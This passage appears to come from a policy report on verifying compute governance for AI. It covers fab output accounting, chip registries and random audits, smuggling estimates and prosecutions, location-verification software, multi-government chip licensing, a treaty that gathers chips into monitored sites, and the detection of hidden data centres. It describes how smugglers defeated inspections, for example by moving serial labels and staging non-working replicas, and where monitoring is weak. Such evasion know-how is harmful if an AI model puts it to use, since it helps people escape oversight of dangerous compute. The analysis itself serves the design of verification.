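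Packaging records are less useful on their own because TSMC both makes the processors and does most of the packaging, so it could enter the same false figure in both sets of records. The memory comes from other companies, in South Korea and the United States, which would also have to falsify their records. If the fab instead smuggled out bare processors, the buyer would still need 180,000 memory stacks and an advanced packaging line to use a month's supply.

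Inspectors would have to keep the account running for several months to tell hidden output from late deliveries. With about 16 weeks between fabrication and shipment, this fab would have roughly 1.5 million declared processors on their way to customers. A gap of 30,000 is 2% of that and could come from a late delivery. A gap of that kind would close when the delivery arrived, but it would keep growing if the fab were hiding output.

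### Protecting the fab's secrets

Yield is commercially sensitive because it shows how well a process works and what each chip costs to make. Inspectors could stay out of the production area, count sealed containers of wafers as they leave it, and watch the test machines sort processors into passes and failures. They don't need to know why a processor failed or what happens in the hundreds of steps before testing.

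They could also check the yield by retesting a sample. If faults occurred independently, they would need to test about 700 processors, or a dozen wafers, to tell a 75% yield from a 70% yield with reasonable confidence. But faults tend to cluster on particular wafers and batches, so a reliable sample would have to be larger and cover several weeks.

But this would reveal the yield to the inspectors. One way around this comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have designed "information barriers", devices that measure a warhead and display only whether it passes. A computer inside the fab could likewise take in the wafer, test, scrap and memory counts and report only whether they balance. Both sides would have to trust the computer, so each would want to examine its hardware and software beforehand.

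The fab could also commit to its records by sending the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its production log each day. This short code changes if anyone alters an entry but does not reveal the contents. Later the inspectors would choose a few wafers at random and ask for their entries. The fab could not rewrite those entries without being detected, and the rest of the log would stay private.

These methods need development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technology for inspecting fabs as "medium", meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. They rate the technology for confirming that a fab has shut down as "high", because satellite images and electricity use can show this. A complete halt to production would therefore be easier to verify than a quota, which requires estimating yield, but it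 would be much harder to agree on.

### Identity numbers, a registry and audits

Once accelerators leave the packaging plant, inspectors need to follow individual chips, not just count the total. Each chip would receive a unique identity, and a registry would record its model, owner and location. To maintain a chain of custody, both parties would have to report every transfer. The packaging plant would register the chip, the server maker would confirm its arrival and link it to a particular server, and the data centre would confirm installation. If the receiving company did not confirm a shipment within, say, 30 days of dispatch, the registry would alert the authorities.

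Broken chips need to be tracked too, because an operator with 100,000 accelerators could report 3,000 working ones as failed over a year and sell them. Requiring the operator to return failed boards before it gets replacements would make this harder.

The simplest way to identify a chip is by a serial number on a label, but anyone can move the label to another machine. A secret key stored inside the chip gives stronger identification. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the registry checks that only that chip could have produced the reply. The inspector would need to disconnect the server from the network first, or a fake chip could forward the number to the real chip elsewhere. The H100 already has such a key, which lets cloud customers confirm that they are using a genuine chip.

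Random audits make the registry hard to falsify at modest cost. Suppose an operator has sold 5% of its accelerators. If inspectors choose 60 from the registry at random and ask to see them, the chance that all 60 are there is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

The same sample size works for a site with 10,000 chips or 100,000, because the odds of detection depend on the proportion missing. If only 0.5% were missing, inspectors would have to check about 600 chips. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and give little notice, so the operator cannot borrow replacements.

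Chipmakers already count wafers and test processors, so most of the new cost would be for inspectors, secure records and visits to data centres. A 0.1% fee on a $40,000 accelerator would be $40, which would raise $200 million a year if five million were sold. The money should go to the inspectorate, because an auditor hired by the chipmaker would have a reason to accept a yield figure that suited the chipmaker.

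Deciding who can see the registry could be harder than paying for it. The registry would show the location and computing power of every large data centre, including those that serve armies and intelligence agencies. Barnett and colleagues summarise a strategy in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from building dangerous AI. A state that feared such an attack would see the registry as a list of targets. Governments might accept a system in which each sees only the chips on its own territory and the international inspectorate alone sees them all. A company buying used accelerators could check whether anyone had reported them missing without seeing other ownership records.

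### How many chips have been smuggled

Smuggling since 2022 gives some idea of how many chips are diverted without such a system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

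Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method started from the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total for allegations that might be wrong and raised it for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The other method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

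The estimate of how many chips are smuggled depends heavily on how many go undetected. Epoch AI thinks the authorities and the press have found between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. If they had found 200,000, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%.

Other estimates are similar but not really independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Combining this with press reports, it estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk used that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI based its model of dealers partly on CNAS's work.

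Trade statistics can also be used to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also arise because importers often record where goods originated, while exporters record where they are going next. A registry would allow the same comparison for each chip, which would remove most of that ambiguity.

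Public records of individual sales reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought within larger contracts. These finds help show the routes but cover only a tiny part of a trade probably worth billions.

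### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send advanced servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded the company, Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan and Sun was a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant.

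The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, as does the full scale of the scheme. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and most went on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in the spring of 2025.

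According to the indictment, the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors. CFO Dive reports that they used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on other machines. Prosecutors say Sun helped stage replicas in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real servers.

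If the account is accurate, officials had a paper trail, serial numbers and an in-person visit to go on, and the scheme was designed to get past all three. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors as "high", meaning that there is no technical obstacle. The Supermicro case suggests that the main difficulty is dishonest participants. An inspector who had run an authentication check on a few randomly chosen chips would probably have noticed that the servers did not work.

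### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is a less settled case. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI therefore treats 50,000 as potentially missing. Some might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

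If 50,000 of 136,000 chips really were missing, a random audit would have revealed this very quickly. An inspector who picked ten chips at random from a registry would have about a 1% chance of finding all ten.

Official statements confirm an investigation of Megaspeed, but not that the company committed a crime. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officers that June, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed, though it said 17 people in six other investigations faced charges over smuggled chips.

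A week later the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which bars it from buying advanced chips without a licence. According to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the Department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other listed companies were involved in diversion or would be. This judgement about risk requires less proof than a conviction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police found too little evidence that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had made false statements in buying servers, but they issued a stern warning for false information that played down her role in the company (HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*). Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

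### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export rules or knowingly diverted anything.

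Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company resisted an inspection of some of its chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) notes that Nvidia's general counsel had given contradictory testimony the day before. Senator Elizabeth Warren also challenged Huang over an earlier claim to know where every Nvidia chip was, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

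Huang blamed the length of the supply chain and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". This is a questionable defence of Nvidia, whose own staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and could ask for more. But it is a good argument for a chain of custody, because each seller knows its immediate customer and no company has a duty to connect the records.

### What exists today

| Part of the system | In law or practice in late 2026 | Arrangement that needs it most |
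|---|---|---|
| Counts of wafers and working processors | Companies' own records, and partial quarterly reports to the US government | Production quota |
| Counts of HBM stacks and packaged accelerators | Companies' own records | Production quota, or a chip bank's claim on future output |
| Unique identities | Serial numbers, and secret keys in some chips | Export licences and reserves |
| Registry of owners and locations | No international registry | Chips in return for safety commitments |
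| Chain of custody | Separate sales and export records, with monthly reports on some shipments | Export licences |
| Audits | Occasional government checks and suppliers' own visits | Chips in return for safety commitments |

A production quota depends most on access to the fab, because a falsely reported yield could hide excess chips before any reached a customer. Export licences can work without a count of total output, but they fail if chip transfers go undetected. Conditional supply agreements need the registry and audits for as long as the chips remain useful, since a customer might comply for two years and then sell the chips to a buyer who hasn't agreed to the conditions. Joint ventures can rely more on their partners, who have financial reasons to count the output. In a black-box plant, though, the partners would have to trust the technology supplier's yield figures or bring in inspectors.

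Governments and companies have begun to fill some of the gaps. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times (Fortune (2025)). Nvidia is developing a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence and has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces tough questions from US lawmakers*. These measures still leave Nvidia to report on its own customers. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act would add export controls and have support from both parties, but Congress has passed neither. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of successfully lobbying against similar provisions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking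 Committee*).

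## Checking installed chips and finding undeclared ones

Shipping records might show that a data centre in Malaysia received 10,000 accelerators, but they wouldn't show what the operator does with them or whether another operator nearby has 10,000 that nobody reported. An agreement that limits AI training would have to cover both. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden.

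They then ask which task becomes impossible first as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. Monitoring known facilities remains feasible, because inspectors who can't verify what the chips are doing can still insist on cutting the power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible, because few companies make them and governments could halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor. If much weaker chips became dangerous, someone might build a secret fab, but the fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

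Hidden data centres are the main weakness in verification. A violation that takes less compute can fit in a smaller data centre, and small data centres look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical limits, but law or national sovereignty might stop inspectors before those limits do. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

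### Checks on declared chips

Once an operator has declared its chips, inspectors could check them in several ways. Some methods rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its enclosure that report on or restrict the chip's use.

| Check | What it can prove | What the inspector learns | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The chip is within some distance of a known server | The chip's identity and rough location | In commercial use, with limited precision |
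| Signed report from the chip | The chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Its model and configuration, and perhaps one day its workload | Commercial for identity, experimental for workloads |
| Renewable licence | The issuer approved the chip's use at the last renewal | Little about how the operator uses it | Proposed designs |
| Approval by several parties | No government gave permission alone | Whatever the approvers ask to see | Proposed designs |
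| Power and network measurement | Whether chips are running, and whether large-scale training is plausible | Power use and volume of traffic | Ordinary equipment, unproven for a treaty |
| Inspectors on site | The chips are there and the operator's declarations hold up | Possibly code, data and the layout of the site | Ready, with precedents in other fields |

The location check depends on how fast signals travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark" server that sends a message to the chip, which answers with proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

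10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A server in Kuala Lumpur that received this answer would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because congestion can make a nearby chip seem distant. The check also assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip, and it cannot locate a chip that the owner has disconnected.

The same key can sign a report on the chip's firmware. Checking compliance with a training limit would require much more, because inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what the chip had computed. Researchers have proposed protocols for this that would keep the model private. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded monitoring through chip hardware as "low", meaning that it had no working prototypes. They gave location tracking the same grade,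 but commercial software has since made it possible, at least for customers who cooperate.

A renewable licence would go further and control whether the chip can run. The chip's firmware would require a signed permit that expires, and the issuer would renew it only if the owner was still following the rules. The "offline" version would not need a network connection, which suits secure sites. A major difference between accelerators and nuclear fuel is that fuel gets used up. Renewable licences would remove that difference, because owners would need new permits to keep their chips running, as reactor operators need new fuel.

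Power and network measurements reveal less about the operator's business, and they work on chips without special security features. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running a finished one, so inspectors could measure the traffic between servers, or require connections slow enough to make large-scale training impractical. Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre-level monitoring as "high". But new training methods that need less communication would weaken the test.

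On-site inspectors can establish the most, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A data centre's customers would worry more about secrecy than an electricity company does, because an inspector who checks a training run thoroughly may see the code and data behind a valuable model.

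### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. According to Wccftech, the software indicates which country a chip is in and has no kill switch.

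The operator installs a small program that reads data such as power use, temperature and errors but changes nothing on the machine. For the integrity check, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and an online service compares them with the values Nvidia expects. The service returns a pass or fail, daily or on request. Nvidia offers this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the software can monitor an H100 or H200 but cannot verify its integrity this way.

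On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software covered more than 100,000 processors at the time. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. An American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval for chips.

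The requirement should make secretly reselling chips riskier, because Nvidia can ask questions when a chip stops sending data. However, Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for operators that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The data goes to Nvidia, which plans to use it in US government audits, so another country that wanted to verify American compliance would learn nothing from it.

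Congress may soon make some form of monitoring compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release saying the bill required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a less strict bill, which did not require companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms.

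The later version would have the Commerce Department require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The word "or" matters, since a company might be able to comply with good stock records and never measure a signal delay. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to put the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. It had not yet become law. (The same package includes the MATCH Act, which now requires companies to get US permission to service restricted chip-making machines in China instead of banning the work outright.)

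### Who holds the keys

Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia information about a chip but no way to turn it off. A renewable licence would let whoever signs the permits turn the chip off. For a buyer, this is a much greater risk than a halt in deliveries. A hospital network that runs on licensed chips could lose its computing within weeks over a trade dispute between its government and Washington. An army would be very unlikely to accept the arrangement. A more reliable off switch would make buyers willing to pay more for chips without one, including slower Chinese chips.

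Buyers also have to trust that the chip contains only the controls they know about. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors, and Nvidia denies that they do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention earlier speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

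One remedy is to require several governments to sign each permit. Suppose five governments hold keys and a permit needs *k* signatures. The number that must refuse in order to stop the chips is

5 − *k* + 1.

If all five governments must sign, any one of them can switch the chips off by refusing. Requiring only three signatures protects the buyer better, because three governments would have to refuse, but it also lets three friendly governments approve a training run that the other two consider dangerous. Aarne and Petrie discuss both consensus and supermajorities, as well as a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The fallback matters a great deal to buyers because it could let chips keep doing ordinary work while the governments argued.

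Splitting the keys does not help if one country designed the hardware that checks them. Aarne and Petrie's mechanism uses a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Rival blocs could each supply one of these processors, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own processor, and countries outside both blocs could rely on the two not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the device's cost, which is small beside the price of a data centre. But either bloc could disable chips by supplying a processor that misbehaves, so the design protects better against a processor that secretly grants permission than against sabotage.

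They also consider having each bloc build the controls for the other's chips, since neither would want to leave its rival a loophole. This might work for the sealed enclosure, but they reject it for the guarantee processor because one bloc could deliberately build a flaw into the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips unexpectedly.

Inspectors would have to watch production too. If they took apart one device in every thousand and someone had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

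1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sampling helps detect a plot to train a large model in secret, which needs many compromised chips. But it is nearly useless against someone copying a finished model out of a protected system, because one compromised device may be enough and the sample would catch it one time in a thousand.

Secure versions of these mechanisms are still some way off. A 2024 study estimated that chips able to withstand a capable government working in secret would take two to five years to develop. A treaty proposal published a year later reported no significant progress and does not rely on such chips.

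### A treaty that gathers chips into monitored sites

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out that treaty in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Taiwan could declare that it would follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

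The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what leading models needed in 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and have supervised access to the data. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers do more within the limit.

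Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. The limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. If inspectors could not tell whether a site was following the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

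The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving the chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space and power. They also considered starting with the largest data centres and working down, which would suit the inspectors' capacity but give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

A more basic objection is that the treaty leaves the world's chips intact. A government that expelled the inspectors would have a complete cluster ready to use, much as one that seized an enrichment plant would have working centrifuges. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve them so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on other countries to respond quickly, if necessary by disabling the site.

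The treaty also depends on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not speed up dangerous research much by themselves. Models have improved considerably since then, so governments negotiating now would probably have to monitor what people ask existing models to do as well as whether anyone is training a new one, even though use is much harder to check than training.

### Finding undeclared data centres

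Public sources show who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had located facilities holding about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or roughly three million, but it was looking only for very large sites, so a determined search could find far more. Manufacturers have also shipped many more chips since that count.

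Tracing a chip to an owner doesn't prove that the owner still has it. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so it probably lists many of them under other owners or no owner.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres. This is unusual because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. However, newer chips do more computing per watt than the H100, so a 10-megawatt site can now hold considerably more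 compute.

The size of site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the limit they enforce. The last two columns of the table use the treaty's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half speed. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the higher limit, 10²⁷ operations.

| H100s at the site | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
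|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites would be a good check on the higher limit but a poor one on the lower. A site small enough to escape them would need more than three years to exceed the higher limit, while an operator with a shipping container of chips could exceed the lower one in four months. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, though their own limit is 16 chips.

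Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Data centres stand out because they draw a steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of other businesses that use about as much power. The electricity company also has to cooperate, which is unlikely if its own government is hiding the site. Aircraft produce sharper images than satellites, but that government can close its airspace to them.

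Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Purchase records could help limit the possible size of a secret cluster. If investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, they guess that about a million would remain untraced, and no secret cluster could be larger than that. A million chips is more than enough for a leading training run, so a suspicious government would be reassured only after much more tracing.

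People who work at a hidden site may be the best remaining source of information about it. A large data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it, and five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers. But a container of 100 chips needs hardly any staff, so a whistleblower is less likely to reveal it.

If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. Until tracking starts, each year's production adds to the chips they would have to look for.

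## Does control of chip supply limit who can build advanced AI?

The case for licensing or sharing chips assumes that governments can limit who builds advanced AI by limiting who gets accelerators. That argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. Governments can withhold advanced chips as they can withhold enriched uranium.
3. States that lose access cannot soon replace the supply.
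4. States with reliable access have less reason to build an independent supply.
5. Those who control the supply will use it for the purpose they give.

If any of the first three premises is false, withholding chips will not stop anyone from building advanced AI. Premise 4 affects how long the control lasts, and premise 5 affects whether anyone outside the controlling group should want that control.

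### Premise 1: advanced AI needs very large amounts of compute

The countries with the most compute have also had the best models. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 American developers have built every model at the top of its capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

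But seven months is a short lead for so much money. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose benchmarks that suit them, but an independent index also ranked Kimi-K3 third in the world.

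Better algorithms explain part of this. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take

100,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 3,700

three years later, and a fixed limit on chips would no longer catch it. The leading developers can use the same algorithms on their 100,000 chips, however, so efficiency helps latecomers reach an old level without helping them catch up.

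Open weights spare the user the cost of training altogether. If each of Kimi-K3's parameters takes up one byte, the model occupies 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141, so a single copy needs about

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips,

plus some memory for the work in progress. Three ordinary servers would do.

The most disputed substitute for compute is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be useful many times.

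In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI companies' models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens, often through proxy services that hid where requests came from, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies also warn that distillation can reduce the need for compute, electricity and basic research.

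The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it helped, because it includes no comparison with a model trained without the extracted data. Its dates are also confusing. The agencies say DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but they list GPT-5, which came out that August, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and the earlier V3. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3.

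Others think distillation explains much less. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in learning to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters much the same. An American official, however, called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

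Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Anthropic detected over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax and 3.4 million from Moonshot, and says DeepSeek's much smaller use probably had a negligible effect. Moonshot built the stronger of the two models despite its lower count. It may have collected more data later, but the counts suggest that a developer's own skill and chips matter a great deal.

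Distillation also depends on someone else training a stronger model first. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American companies can make distillation harder by spotting suspicious accounts, sharing what they find and subtly altering their models' answers, as the agencies recommend. A government could apply these controls on access to models without restricting chips.

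This dependence may not last. CNAS (2026) argues that each round of distillation gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI begins to speed up AI research. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A developer that copies enough research ability from an American model might then rely less on later American models.

If premise 1 is only partly true, controlling chips can still affect who reaches a new ability first and how many people can use it. That could give governments months to fix software or prepare defences against a pathogen. But chip controls would not delay a capable follower by many years, so they are a poor basis for a policy that fails if even one dangerous model reaches the wrong hands.

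### Premise 2: governments can withhold chips as they can withhold enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are physical, hard to produce and countable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the same comparison and urges governments to track chips and prevent rogue actors from getting them.

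AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. A cartel of suppliers works only if it controls an input that nobody can get elsewhere, and the article argues that AI has no such input. Compute comes closest, but smugglers move chips, rivals will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models don't qualify either, because they are software that companies want to sell widely.

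Uranium has been harder to control than this contrast suggests. Natural uranium is fairly common, but the ability to enrich it is scarce, and Pakistan acquired that ability with stolen drawings and parts bought in Europe. The chip industry's equivalent of a centrifuge plant is a fab with its lithography machines, which is much harder to copy. A single EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. Judged by how hard the production facilities are to build, chips may be easier to withhold than enriched uranium.

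The article's argument about the chips themselves is stronger. The nuclear market supplies just over 380 reactor reloads a year, while Nvidia alone will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. Highly enriched uranium has so few civilian uses that inspectors can treat any unexplained quantity as suspicious, but a bank, a drug company or a university might each have a good reason to order 5,000 accelerators. A strict nuclear-style regime for chips would therefore burden far more innocent customers than the nuclear regime does.

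AI Frontiers also points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This difference makes leaks less damaging, though the article treats it as a reason to drop the nuclear comparison. A nuclear inspectorate would have failed if a third of a country's enriched uranium had been smuggled in. Chinese companies seem to have obtained about a third of their compute through smuggling, yet American companies still have many times more compute than they do.

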